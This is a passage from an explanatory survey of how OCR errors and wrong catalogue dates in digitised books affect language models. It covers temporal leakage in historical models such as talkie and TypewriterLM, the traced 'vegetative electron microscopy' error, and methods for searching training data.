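French lost twice as much as English despite having half the error rate, so a corpus's character error rate predicts the harm poorly. The German results are hard to interpret because native speakers rated the correctness of the German reference answers at only 1.59 out of 5, and the researchers concluded that the supposedly corrected text was full of OCR errors.

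Part of the drop comes from models copying OCR errors into their answers. In one German example, a model named the man who read out a report as "Bürgermeistet Mousson", repeating the OCR's misspelling of *Bürgermeister* (mayor). Exact-match scoring counts this as wrong, though a person would understand the answer. On a measure that compares meanings, no model lost more than 9% in any language.

On 513 English questions, when a model first corrected the OCR text, exact matches rose from 9.4% to 12.3%, but the share of responses that contained the reference answer fell from 46.2% to 43.1%. With human-corrected text, the figures were 16.8% and 58.1%.

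The losses can be large even for modern models. *Detecting Latin in Historical Books with Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on finding Latin passages in ECCO, an 18th-century collection in which about one in four OCR words is wrong. Text-only models lost more than 14 points when given raw OCR, and they fell behind the best model given only page images.

None of this work measures how training on scanned books affects a model. In the prompt experiments, every model had finished training before it saw a raw passage, so the results are not evidence that OCR data produces worse models, though people sometimes cite them as such.

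### Why the estimates of harm differ

The published results on training seem to contradict each other. When Ru and colleagues added blocks of random tokens that made up 20% of the training data, the loss on clean text rose by only about 1%. The talkie developers found that training on raw OCR reduced learning efficiency by 70%. Langlais and colleagues, who built Common Corpus, acknowledge that OCR errors are a considerable challenge for models but suggest that they might even help a model handle typing errors.

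Much of the conflict comes from the measures used, because a small rise in loss can correspond to a large waste of data. With ten billion tokens of clean web text, Subramanyam and colleagues measured a loss of 3.58. When a quarter of the tokens were wrong, the loss was 3.67. Interpolating between their results for clean text gives about 3.68 for three billion tokens. Cutting the clean data by 70% would therefore raise the loss by only about 3%, roughly as much as the wrong tokens did.

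If learning efficiency is a ratio of compute, the talkie result is about what one would expect from text in which a quarter of the tokens are wrong. The match is rough. The formula that Subramanyam and colleagues fitted to all their results implies less damage, with such text worth about half as much clean text, and their random tokens differ from OCR errors. Still, a 3% rise in loss and a 70% fall in efficiency may well reflect the same amount of damage.

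Scores also depend on the test text. Kocur's Polish models, trained mostly on scanned periodicals, predicted unseen scanned text better than two modern Polish models did, one of them far larger. Period spelling and vocabulary probably explain much of the difference, but the unseen pages also contain the same kinds of OCR error as the training pages, and a model that has learned to predict those errors scores better. Kocur did not train a matching model on clean text, so the figures don't show how much the errors harmed the models.

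The share of noise explains more of the disagreement. The talkie test appears to have used models trained only on OCR text. Random noise made up at most a fifth of the data in the study by Ru and colleagues. In *Agaram 2.5B*, the Tamil model, OCR text makes up about 2% of tokens for most of training and 0.9% in the final stage. If 2% of a corpus is raw OCR text, and a model learns only 30% as much from it as from clean text, the loss is equivalent to about 1.4% of the corpus. The developer of a general model could easily miss that, but a historical model has little else to train on, so the loss applies to nearly all of its data.

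The kind of noise matters too. Blocks of random tokens leave the clean text around them untouched, while OCR errors damage the sentences themselves. Misread words also split into extra tokens, so a page with a third of its words damaged, like the *Oz* sample, might need nearly 50% more tokens. Experiments that swap one token for another don't include this increase.

The talkie result is compatible with scattered errors averaging out, because each error still leaves the model with one fewer example of the correct word. Levine and colleagues measured how well their models learned but did not report whether the models themselves wrote "everytliinff".

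Model size is the hardest of these explanations to check. The random-noise studies used small models, and the talkie developers do not give a size for their test models. Kocur trained models of 47, 107 and 349 million parameters, but all on the same scanned corpus. In the study by Todorov and Colavizza, BERT and ALBERT beat the simpler models only in German, which had the most training text. German also had a very high error rate, so the effects of text quantity and error rate can't be separated. Nobody seems to have trained models of several sizes on matched OCR and human transcriptions, which would be needed to tell whether larger models are less affected by OCR errors.

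### Could OCR errors help with typing errors?

Langlais and colleagues mention this possibility in one sentence and do not test it. They trained two models on Common Corpus, with 350 million and 1.2 billion parameters, and judged them comparable to other models of their size. The smaller one picked the grammatical sentence from a pair 77.4% of the time, slightly more often than a similar model from Google (76.2%). On two common-sense tests with two options per question, it scored 50.9% and 53.3%, close to guessing, and Google's model did little better. These scores show that a corpus with a lot of OCR text can produce a working small model, but not whether the OCR errors helped or hurt, because the developers did not train another version without them.

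Todorov and Colavizza cite two studies in which BERT, which was trained on mostly well-edited text, was sensitive to people's writing mistakes. Training on text with OCR errors could plausibly help, because a model that has seen many damaged words might learn to rely more on the surrounding sentence. But OCR programs confuse letters that look alike, such as "h" and "li", while typists swap letters or hit a neighbouring key, so training on "tlie" may not help much with "teh". It might help more with text from other bad scans, which is closer to what the models in *MultiOCR-QA* had to handle.

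Comparing two models like those in the talkie experiment could show whether training on OCR text makes a model more robust to typing errors. Both models would answer the same questions with and without added typing errors. The model trained on OCR text would be more robust if its score dropped less when the errors were added, even if it scored lower on the clean questions.

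## Wrong dates in the training data of historical language models

An error in a book's catalogue record can affect a model even if the text is transcribed perfectly. Models are normally pretrained on the text without its record, so a wrong date or subject can only affect them indirectly.

Wrong dates most often affect the training data by changing which books are selected. The corpus of a historical language model with a 1930 cut-off will include a 1935 book catalogued as 1925 and leave out a 1925 book catalogued as 1935. Wrongly excluded books are very hard to notice, so tests of historical models mostly find books that were wrongly included.

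Metadata can also determine how often a document appears in training. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) trained a model on Chinese texts from before 1840 and weighted them by type of book. Texts from before the Han dynasty had a weight of up to 2.5, and the Buddhist and Daoist canons had a weight of 0.5. A Buddhist text misfiled with the pre-Han works could therefore receive up to five times its intended weight.

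Finally, developers can write metadata into the training text. Kocur cites Dhingra and colleagues (2022), who tell the model which time a text refers to so that users can ask for facts as of a particular date. If a developer put the publication year at the top of every book, the model would learn from the 1899 placeholder in Google's records to expect modern prose after "1899". Library stamps and scanning notices also often get into the text by accident.

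Historical language models are useful for studying the selection of training data because a misdated document can give the model knowledge of events after its cut-off date. The presence of text written after that date in the training data is called temporal leakage. In a general model, the same document would be one of millions of modern texts, so the error would be harder to notice.

### Talkie and the New Deal

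The cut-off for talkie's training data is 31 December 1930. To keep out later text, Levine and colleagues built a classifier that searched each document for short word sequences typical of a later period, but some later text got through. When asked who was US president in 1936 and which important laws he had signed, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and three laws from the New Deal, his programme against the Depression. Roosevelt was governor of New York in 1930, so the model could have produced his name by chance, but not the laws. The answer gave 1935 as the date of two laws that Congress passed in 1933.

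The developers attribute this knowledge to an earlier version with 7 billion parameters, although a caption names the released version, which has 13 billion. They also report that the larger model could give some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

Levine and colleagues list two ways later text can enter the training data. Modern documents may have the wrong date, and old documents may include later additions, such as an editor's introduction or footnotes. They do not say which caused the Roosevelt answer. They also found that modern OCR systems based on vision-language models tend to insert modern facts into old texts, so the transcription of a correctly dated page from 1920 can contain later knowledge even if the book has no later additions.

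Anachronisms may also come from training after pretraining. Levine and colleagues used one of Anthropic's Claude models to judge talkie's answers and another to hold practice conversations with it, and they acknowledge that this inevitably made talkie's behaviour less true to the period. They present the Roosevelt answer as a failure to filter the pretraining text, but a chatbot's answer alone can't show that.

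### "Digitized by Google"

TimeCapsuleLLM is a series of small models trained on texts from 1800 to 1875. Version 0.5, with 123 million parameters, still wrote "Digitized by Google", according to the project's description, *TimeCapsule LLM*. Luo and colleagues attribute the phrase to a larger version, with 1.3 billion parameters. Google adds this notice to its scans of old books, so a correctly dated book from 1850 can contain it. The phrase therefore doesn't show that any book had the wrong date.

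A later paper, *TimeCapsule* (Grigorian and Yaghoobian, 2026), describes a version with 1.2 billion parameters. Its corpus contains 136,302 documents that the Internet Archive dated to 1800–1875. Grigorian and Yaghoobian report that no year after 1875 appears in the corpus, and take this to confirm that they kept later text out.

That result is hard to believe. The corpus's 16 billion words of OCR text should contain at least a few misread years, and genuine books from the 1860s sometimes mention loans or leases that end decades later. The paper's cleaning steps standardised characters and spacing, removed scanning debris and discarded very short texts, but none of them removed years. Even if the count is right, it would miss a modern introduction that doesn't mention a year.

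### TypewriterLM and 2,344 events

Luo and colleagues, who released TypewriterLM in June 2026 with a cut-off of 1913, took more precautions. They kept only Harvard volumes with two OCR scores above 92, and removed paragraphs of fewer than 100 characters. Besides ownership stamps, they deleted:

- library mottoes, catalogue identifiers and notes about donors
- web addresses and fragments of web code
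- title-page lines with a book's price or its publisher's address
- credits for editors and shorthand writers, as in the records of London's Old Bailey court

They then collected 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines and tested the model in two ways. The first measured how surprising it found a description of each event and its year:

surprise = −ln(p) / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

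Here p is the probability the model gives to the whole description, and the result is in bits per byte. TypewriterLM's average rose from 1.24 for events up to its cut-off to 1.60 for later events. The rise began shortly before 1913.

A rise like this is weak evidence of a clean corpus. Luo and colleagues also tested the standard base model of GPT-1900, whose training data was meant to stop at 1900. That data includes some later material, according to the page for a related model, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*. The base model's surprise still rose from 1.46 to 2.04, proportionally more than TypewriterLM's.

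The second test asked the models to explain each event and give its year. Luo and colleagues removed events whose description contained a year, and then those that a modern Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, could not explain and date correctly. This left 1,744 events. Gemini also marked the answers. The strict rule required the right year and a correct detail that was not in the question, while the relaxed rule required only the detail.

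| Model | Cut-off | Earlier events, strict | Earlier events, relaxed | Later events, strict | Later events, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, chat version | 1930 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, base | 1913 | 0.9% | 6.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| TypewriterLM, question-answering version | 1913 | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

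For the question-answering version of TypewriterLM, 0.1% is one event out of 1,168, and 0.6% is seven. Such low rates are evidence against a leak only if the model can recall what it has read. TimeCapsuleLLM's perfect score on later events is almost no evidence against a leak, because the model could not fully answer any question about earlier events.

The test can also miss a leak in a more capable model. Talkie scored 0.0% on later events under the strict rule, yet in a previous run it had correctly dated the start of the New Deal to 1933. The test also covers only famous events, so it would probably miss a leaked book about anything else.

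### Volumes dated by the start of a series

Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks to likely sources. The model answered that Czechoslovakia became a republic on 27 November 1918. The likely source is a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, which gives the date as 18 October 1918, so only the year matches. An earlier version of the model also described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably from a volume of the *Journal of the House of Representatives*.

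Both publications are long-running series, one started in 1882 and the other in 1789. The filter used the main date in the catalogue record, which for a series can be the year it began rather than the year a particular volume was published. A volume from the 1960s could therefore pass the filter as a document from 1789.

Cargnelutti and colleagues had left such publications out of their count of usable dates, but a later developer still used the date field for them. Luo and colleagues plan a filter that checks individual documents. They have not yet found the source of a third leak, in which the model gave 1919 as the year the International Labour Organization was founded.

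### Checking 298,102 Polish documents

Kocur's audit of Wieszcz-XIX, the Polish corpus with a cut-off at the end of 1918, looked for evidence of wrong dates inside the documents as well as in the catalogue. The audit ran before training, so the models were not trained on the documents it rejected.

Kocur first searched for modern vocabulary, which required a surprising amount of historical knowledge. "Stalin" appears as a surname in the press of 1914, and the Polish words for aeroplane, airfield and tank were in use by 1918. Political campaigners used the phrase "Polish People's Republic" in 1905–07, decades before the communist state of that name. After reading such words in context, Kocur dropped more from his list than he added. He kept words like "hitler" and "gestapo" and excluded any document that contained one.

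The audit also excluded any document that contained a copyright line, an ISBN or the phrase "all rights reserved".

Other evidence needed support from the spelling. Polish once allowed both "komisya" and "komisja" for "commission", but after a reform in 1918 only the *-cja* ending was standard. A text that uses *-cja* almost everywhere may therefore be modern, but many older newspapers already preferred it. In the city of Lwów, *Gazeta Lwowska* used *-cja* in 5% of cases and *Dziennik Polski* in 98%. Kocur therefore never excluded a document for its spelling alone.

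A document containing a web address or a word such as "internet" or "komputer" was excluded only if at least half of its relevant words had the *-cja* ending. A document with two later years in phrases such as "in the year 1925" was excluded if at least 80% of those words had the ending, and one with three such years was excluded if at least 20% did.

The spelling check prevented some old books from being mistaken for modern ones because of OCR errors. In Orgelbrand's encyclopedia, the OCR had misread the year 1289 as 1989, so a simple search for later years would have treated the 19th-century work as a modern one with a wrong catalogue date. Kocur kept 249 documents with several later dates but mostly old spelling, and published the list for others to review. Some later dates are genuine, such as 1968 for the final payment on a loan from 1908.

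The rules excluded these numbers of documents:

| Reason | Documents |
|---|---|
| Weaker modern words or web addresses, with modern spelling | 1,532 |
| Publishers' notices | 900 |
| Later dates, with modern spelling | 525 |
| Clearly modern words | 450 |
| Duplicates | 418 |
| Catalogue of Wolne Lektury, the library of transcribed literature | 277 |
| Exclusions by hand | 33 |
| Scans of modern editions | 13 |

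Some documents matched more than one rule, so the counts add up to more than the total of 3,733 documents, or 2.47% of the text. Not all of these were misdated. The exclusions by hand include 32 empty files, and the largest group may include some genuine old newspapers. For example, a 1900 issue of *Dziennik Polski* would match that group's rule if a library had stamped its web address on the scan.

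### What the catalogue dates missed

A modern edition that avoids modern words would pass all these searches, so Kocur also checked where documents came from. Of the 3,978 Internet Archive documents from outside the Polish digital libraries, 13 were scans from the archive's lending collections, which hold modern editions still in copyright. Another 27 were user uploads with no rights statement. The catalogue date flagged none of the 40. Kocur excluded the 13 scans but kept the uploads, which had passed the text searches.

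Wolne Lektury files works by literary period, which doesn't show when they were translated. After training, Kocur found 90 documents, 0.04% of the corpus, that were certainly too late, including 11 volumes of Proust in a translation from the late 1930s. Counting every translation or work by someone who lived past 1918 raises the figure to 0.38%, which is an upper limit for this source.

The exclusions removed all 331 documents containing "hitler", because the rules excluded every document with that word. Better evidence that they worked is that date phrases from the 1920s to the 1950s fell by 46% to 72% in each decade. Kocur read samples of the remaining phrases and judged them to be mostly misread or future dates. But Kocur's line cleaning had already removed 47% of the four-digit numbers between 1919 and 2029, so some evidence of late documents was probably gone before the audit.

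The models trained on this corpus behaved like models of their period. The largest needed about 3.1 more bits per byte for modern terms than for period ones, while two modern Polish models showed no such gap. The result was almost the same for 14 modern terms that Kocur had not used as filters, such as "penicillin" and "radar". When asked when the Berlin Wall fell, the model answered 1896 and described a building collapse that killed a crown prince. These results suggest that little text from after the period got into the corpus, but a small model could easily have been trained on a few modern books without retaining their content.

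### A surname read as a dynasty

The collections Liu used for a first attempt at a Chinese model give no publication dates, so a program assigned each book to the first dynasty named in its opening lines. The writer Liang Qichao died in 1929, but the program matched his surname to the Liang dynasty and dated his collected works to the sixth century.

The corpus was supposed to end in 1840, but it contained hardly any text from the Qing dynasty, which began in 1644, and it included scattered 20th-century works. A search for eight markers of late text flagged 327 of 11,980 training files, and 22 of these seemed to be entirely late works.

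The problem appeared when Liu gave the model the Qing reign names in order, up to the one current in 1840. The model assigned the highest probability to the first character of the next reign name. It also generated "what is now called a train" as an explanation of an old word for a train.

To repair the corpus, Liu had Claude Sonnet 5.5 date 9,643 books from their titles, categories, lengths and first 160 characters. In six of the 33 batches, it assigned labels by category rather than title by title. Further rules removed books and paragraphs with obvious signs of later text. In the model trained on the new corpus, the first character of the next reign name fell from first place to 203rd.

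Liu then searched for signs of late text that the rules had not used. This is a fairer test than counting the words a filter has just deleted, and it found a good deal:

- 14 dates from 1841 to 1850, because the rules on reign names began with 1851
- at least four whole books that were probably too late
- a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its editor of 1924
- 15 notes by Japanese copyists and editors, dated 1841 to 1928

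The new dates are also generated metadata, and Liu checked only 150 of them by hand, mostly from the riskiest groups. *Filling the Temporal Void*, by Momen, Schaaf and Mehler, also used language models to recover missing publication years, in this case for Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books, from sources including Wikipedia and the books' own text. Errors in such dates could lead a developer who relied on them to choose the wrong training documents.

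### Telling the causes apart

Mistakes by software or people, and additions by later editors, can all give a historical language model knowledge from after its cutoff date. Testing the finished model cannot show which of these was the cause. Talkie could have learned about the New Deal from a misdated 1936 book or from a modern introduction to a 1910 book, and its answer would be the same.

Liu could identify software errors in the training documents' dates because the dating rule was simple and its mistakes were easy to reconstruct. Later additions are also fairly easy to recognise by reading the text, as with the 1924 notes in the medical classic. Kocur's search for publishers' notices, however, excludes whole documents, both modern books and old books with modern notices, so the 900 it excluded can't be divided between the two.

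None of these projects traced a leak to a date that a person had typed wrongly. Such errors surely exist, since a Google employee once dated *The Bonfire of the Vanities* to 1888. But a catalogue record seldom shows who or what supplied the date, so a typing error usually can't be told apart from a bad guess by software. The serials in TypewriterLM's corpus involved neither kind of error, because the catalogue dated the series correctly and the filter misapplied that date.

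### Adding later text on purpose

Another part of Liu's study comes closest to a controlled experiment. Liu trained two models of 294 million parameters on nearly the same corpus. The first model's training text stopped at 1840, and the second's also included 34.3 million characters of later text, mostly court records, which added 2.7% to the corpus. Liu then measured how well each model predicted a 20th-century history of the Qing dynasty, relative to a modern model.

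Relative surprise was higher for events after 1840 than for events up to 1820, by 33% in the model that stopped at 1840 and by 16% in the model with later text. The two models' results were almost identical for events before the 1820s, when the added records begin, and diverged from then on. A second run of the model that stopped at 1840 gave almost the same result, so chance in training is unlikely to explain the difference.

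Liu accidentally left the court records for 1821 to 1861 out of an earlier version of the larger corpus, which provided a further check. The model trained on that version had 5% to 10% higher surprisal than the corrected model for events of the 1820s to 1850s, and about the same surprisal for other decades.

In a second test, Liu asked the same models to match people to their courtesy names, which educated Chinese took as adults, with four options per person. For people born after 1840, the models with and without the later text both scored 34%. Court records rarely give courtesy names, so the later text didn't help. A test can therefore miss a leak if it asks about something the leaked documents don't cover.

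This experiment measures the effect of late text, not of wrong dates. Liu chose the additions deliberately, and they closely match the history used in the test, while misdated books would be a random mixture. Comparing the first, badly dated corpus with the repaired one doesn't isolate the effect of wrong dates either, because the two differed in size and period, and a quarter of the first corpus's training tokens were made-up arithmetic exercises.

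None of these studies isolates the effect of metadata error. Doing so would require training two models on books from the same pool, one on books selected by checked dates and the other on books selected by uncorrected catalogue dates. The effect of weighting the corpus wrongly is equally unclear. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study the mix of sources in their corpus, and Liu's comparisons do not test the weighting of different types of book.

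None of these projects reports testing what happens when the dates written into the training text are wrong. In Krestnikov's experiments, models learned a consistent false rule about as readily as the true one, which suggests that a placeholder date repeated across many books would do more damage than the same number of random typing errors.

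## The case of "vegetative electron microscopy"

Luo and colleagues could trace two of TypewriterLM's leaks to likely sources because they had its training data. Outsiders can't do this with commercial models, whose developers keep the data secret. The one widely reported attempt to follow a digitisation error into such models concerns the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". There is no vegetative electron microscope, but the phrase closely resembles the name of a real technique, scanning electron microscopy (SEM), in which a beam of electrons sweeps across a specimen to form an image. "Vegetative" describes bacteria that are growing, as opposed to dormant spores.

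The phrase appears to come from a 1959 article on bacteria in *Bacteriological Reviews*, which printed its text in two columns. A line in the left column breaks "the vegetative cell wall" after "vegetative", directly opposite the words "electron microscopy" in the right column. Software that reads straight across the page joins them.

### How the phrase came to light

In November 2022, a Russian chemist who uses the pseudonym Paralabrax clathratus noticed the phrase in a paper about breaking down ibuprofen in waste water and commented on PubPeer, a website where scientists discuss published research. The chemist also told Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer in Kazakhstan who looks for fraudulent papers. Magazinov searched Google Scholar, found several more examples, mostly with authors from Iran, and suggested the 1959 article as the source. Retraction Watch reported this in February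 2025 in *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*.

Magazinov suspected paper mills, businesses that produce papers and sell authorship of them. There is some evidence for this in the case of the ibuprofen paper, which Nicholas Wise of the University of Cambridge matched to a 2022 Persian-language Telegram advertisement offering authorship.

In February 2025, Google Scholar listed nearly two dozen articles containing "vegetative electron microscopy" or "vegetative electron microscope". Only the ibuprofen paper had been retracted by then. Springer Nature retracted it in 2024, citing compromised peer review, irrelevant references and nonstandard phrases. Another publisher, MDPI, corrected "vegetative" to "scanning" in a different paper.

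Elsevier defended the phrase after it appeared in a 2024 review of uses for agricultural waste, in a sentence about cellulose that bacteria had made from date syrup. A spokesperson told Retraction Watch that the journal's editor-in-chief accepted it as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". Magazinov replied that bacterial cellulose is not a vegetative structure.

Readers then looked up the paper and pointed out, in the comments on Language Hat's blog post *Vegetative Electron Microscopy*, that the sentence summarises a 2011 study by other researchers, who had used scanning electron microscopy. The editor was therefore defending a term for a method that nobody had used. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) reports that Elsevier later issued a correction and that 22 papers contained the phrase by then.

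### One dot in Persian

The Persian words for "scanning" (*robeshi*) and "vegetative" (*royashi*) differ by a single dot. If a typist gets the dot wrong or software misreads it, "scanning electron microscope" becomes "vegetative electron microscope", and an accurate translation carries the mistake into English. Snoswell and colleagues think this is how the phrase got into the English captions and abstracts of two Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019.

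This explanation requires neither a bad scan nor a language model. It also accounts for the many papers that print the correct abbreviation beside the wrong name, as in "the vegetative electron microscope (SEM)", followed by the model number of a Philips instrument. An author translating a Persian description of an ordinary SEM could easily write this, whereas the 1959 article, which is about bacterial cell walls, is an unlikely source for it.

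Readers of Language Hat disagreed about how the mistake happened. One blamed machine translation, because they thought a human translator would have noticed the mismatch with "SEM". Another suggested that the two errors reinforced each other, since a translator who doubted the phrase might have searched for it, found the misread 1959 page and decided that the term was real. Nobody has evidence of this, but it would explain how an old scanning error could matter without involving any model.

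### What the models were asked

Snoswell and colleagues at Queensland University of Technology wanted to know why the phrase became more common in the 2020s. They suspected that researchers were getting it from language models. To test this, they gave several models snippets of the original papers and checked whether each model continued with the nonsense phrase or something sensible.

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, consistently produced "vegetative electron microscopy". Two earlier models, OpenAI's GPT-2 and Google's BERT, did not, but the later GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 did. For one version of GPT-3.5, the team published a screenshot in which the 17 most likely completions all gave the phrase and were 2.2 times as likely as the next prediction.

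The researchers then compared what they knew of each model's training data and concluded that the most likely source was Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that a small nonprofit has been collecting since 2008. It supplied 80% of the tokens in GPT-3's training data, according to a Mozilla report quoted in *The triumph of the data raccoons* (2026). GPT-2 was trained on a much smaller selection of web pages, and BERT on books and Wikipedia. In an interview for Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real*, Witzenberger said that the problem appears only from GPT-3 onwards. The team could name Common Crawl only because OpenAI had disclosed using it.

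Snoswell and colleagues reported the test in a short article for the general public. They do not give the full set of prompts, how many times they ran each one, or numerical results, apart from the screenshot. They do not seem to have published a fuller study since, and nobody seems to have published a test of models newer than Claude 3.5.

### From the scan to GPT-3

The first part of the explanation is fairly well supported. The page exists, its columns line up as described, and a Google search for the phrase returned the article.

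There is also good evidence that GPT-3 learned the phrase, which has no correct alternative. Prompting it with text from the 1950s papers was sensible, because a passage about bacterial spores is unlikely to make a model draw on Iranian papers about waste water. If GPT-3 continues such a passage with the phrase, its training data probably included the misread page.

The test shows only that a model probably trained on the misread text. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) found that models can reproduce passages that had been filtered out of their training data. Its examples include numbered lists of articles and course descriptions, whose continuation is easy to guess. A nonsense phrase is much harder to guess, so this objection is weaker here. The researchers could easily check it by running the same test on passages from similar two-column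 papers that no software has misread. If a model joined words across those columns too, it would be guessing.

The case for Common Crawl is weaker, because it depends on the phrase being absent from the training data of GPT-2 and BERT. GPT-3 was more than 100 times as large as GPT-2, and Wei and colleagues found that larger models memorise text from fewer copies. GPT-2's training data could have contained the phrase once or twice without the model retaining it. BERT's failure is even weaker evidence, since its developers trained it to fill gaps in a text rather than continue one. GPT-3 could also have learned the phrase from the two book collections in its training data, which OpenAI has never described in detail. Common Crawl is still the best guess because it was by far the largest source.

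### From GPT-3 to the papers

The last step made the story famous, but it has the least support. The 2017 and 2019 papers came out before GPT-3, so GPT-3 can't have caused the error in them. The ibuprofen paper was already in print when the chemist flagged it in November 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of that month. The phrase could have come from GPT-3 through some other program, but nobody has shown that it did.

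The test is also weak evidence of what a model would write for someone writing such a paper. In a description of methods, "electron microscopy" nearly always follows "scanning" or "transmission", so a model should suggest "vegetative" only if the writer has already used the word, for example in a mistranslated draft. The model might then leave the mistake in place or repeat it, but it would not have introduced it.

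The Persian explanation, in which two words differing by a single dot were confused, also fits the fact that most of the early examples had Iranian authors. A flaw in GPT-3 does not easily explain that pattern, since people all over the world write papers with the same few commercial models. If a paper mill was reusing its own text, as Magazinov suspected, the 22 papers may also come from only a handful of separate mistakes.

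Models could still have spread the phrase. A mistranslation could have started it, paper mills could have copied it, and models could have made it look normal to people who used them for translation or editing. But Freethink goes too far in writing that the team has "seemingly proven" Magazinov's theory. The AI Incident Database's *Report 5096* is more careful and files the case under "purported" contamination of training data.

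### What a search of open data could settle

OpenAI has not released GPT-3's training data, so outsiders cannot search it directly, but there are good substitutes. *WIMBD* describes a search tool run by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research organisation. The tool covers two of these substitutes, OpenWebText, which is an imitation of GPT-2's training data, and C4, a cleaned-up sample of Common Crawl that Google researchers made before GPT-3 came out. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and Choi, 2025) describes a newer tool that can search 46 terabytes of web text for an exact phrase and has a public web page for queries.

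If a search found the phrase in C4 but not in OpenWebText, the argument for Common Crawl would be much stronger. If both contained it, GPT-2 probably had the chance to learn the phrase, and its failure to do so would show only that it was too small. The search would also return the documents containing the phrase. If most of them were Iranian papers, the models would have learned a translation error, and the scan would be almost irrelevant. Nobody seems to have published such a search, although it would take an afternoon.

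C4 is only a small part of Common Crawl, and Ai2 warns that nobody knows how closely OpenWebText resembles the original WebText, so failing to find the phrase in either dataset would not prove much.

A fully open model would allow a cleaner test, because anyone can search everything it was trained on. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a system for this around OLMo, Ai2's family of open models. For the largest of these, it covers 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents. The system works in five steps:

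1. It finds every stretch of the model's answer that also appears word for word in the training data, keeping only the longest version of each.
2. It ranks these stretches by multiplying together how common each of their tokens is, and keeps the least probable ones, which tend to be long or to contain unusual words.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. It merges overlapping stretches, and extracts from the same document.
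5. It sorts the documents by how closely they match the question and answer.

Reading through the whole corpus would make the first step too slow, so the developers built an index in advance. It lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it. Finding a phrase is then like looking up a word in a dictionary, and an average answer takes about 4.5 seconds.

Even in this case, Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that the document caused the answer. The phrase might occur in 30 documents when the model learned it from only two. Testing this would require retraining the model, or at least a smaller one like it, without those documents.

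### The loop, and why it is hard to break

Snoswell and colleagues call the phrase a "digital fossil", meaning an error that AI systems preserve and reinforce until it is almost impossible to remove. The reinforcement happens in a loop. A model learns the phrase from a bad scan and reproduces it in a manuscript. A journal publishes the paper online, a crawler collects it, and the next model trains on both the scan and the new paper.

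Once a new paper uses the phrase, correcting the original scan is no longer enough. The new paper was published digitally, so it has no page image to check, and its text has no OCR errors of its own. It also uses the phrase in a methods section, where other authors might reuse it, rather than in a garbled passage about spores.

Nobody has observed the whole loop for this phrase, since the step from model to paper is unproven, but the general conditions for it exist. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) cites an estimate by Kobak and colleagues that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024. The AI researcher François Chollet told Freethink that he expects the problem to grow as training data include more text written by models.

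Deleting every document that contains the phrase before training would also remove Retraction Watch's report, the article by Snoswell and colleagues, and any correction that quotes the wrong wording, leaving the model with no text that identifies the phrase as nonsense. It would remove the 1959 article too, which is sound bacteriology. Cutting only the three words would keep these documents but leave the rest of the 1959 page scrambled. A filter also works only on phrases that have been identified, and nobody has listed the others on that page.

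The publicity has made the original test harder to repeat. A model trained on web pages from after February 2025 was probably trained on several articles about "vegetative electron microscopy", and could complete the phrase because of them. It would be more useful now to have a new model translate a Persian sentence with the misplaced dot and see whether it corrects the mistake.

### Other traced outputs

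Few other cases have been traced this far, and the best examples don't involve scanning. Freethink mentions Google's AI suggesting glue on pizza, which reporters traced to a joke on Reddit. That feature summarises search results, so it may have taken the joke from a page it had just looked up rather than from its training data.

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) investigated why models keep writing stories about lighthouse keepers called Elias. They had four models from different developers write 20,000 stories in response to requests like "Tell me a story". About 51% mentioned a lighthouse and 26.5% had a character called Elias. One of the models was from the OLMo family, so Hamilton and Mimno could search its training data.

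The words that the models overuse were rare in the data for the earlier training stages. Per million words, "Elias" occurs 2,428 times in the generated stories, but only four times in the fiction used for pretraining and 53 times in the stories used for later training. Only 3,053 of those 78,958 later stories contained any of the 11 overused words. The words were more common in the data for the final stages, in which developers train a model towards preferred answers. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that these stages steer models away from copyrighted characters and adult content and towards harmless stories, but they did not test this.

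Searching training data for "vegetative electron microscopy" can show which sources might have exposed a model to the phrase, but the number of matches may be a poor guide to how often the model will produce it.

The "vegetative electron microscopy" case can't show how common such errors are. Fraud hunters found the phrase because it is absurd and they already suspected the papers it appeared in. Even so, it got past the reviewers of several journals, and an editor-in-chief defended it when asked. A plausible error, such as a misread dosage, would have given nobody a reason to search for it.

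## What correction fixes and what it introduces

The 1959 page behind "vegetative electron microscopy" could be repaired by software that detected the gap between its two columns, if someone still had the scan. A developer who has only the text can correct it with a language model, delete whatever looks damaged, or leave the errors in and try to train a model that tolerates them. All of these remedies remove some errors but add or hide others, which are often harder to find than the ones removed.

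### Reading the scans again

FineBooks, a joint project of Hugging Face and the AI research group EleutherAI, is testing whether open OCR models are good enough to reprocess old public-domain books. It plans to publish the new text as open data, starting with the Biodiversity Heritage Library. In the first benchmark, which Majstorovic and van Strien (2026) describe in *FineBooks*, 14 open models read 2,165 pages from six natural history volumes in English, French, German and Latin. The project compared their output with expert transcriptions made for an earlier EU digitisation programme.

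The best model, dots.mocr, reached 97.6% accuracy, a CER of about 2.4%, and several others came close. Running these models cost between a few cents and a few dollars per thousand pages. At one dollar per thousand, anyone with the images could redo the OCR for all 386 million pages of Institutional Books for about $386,000.

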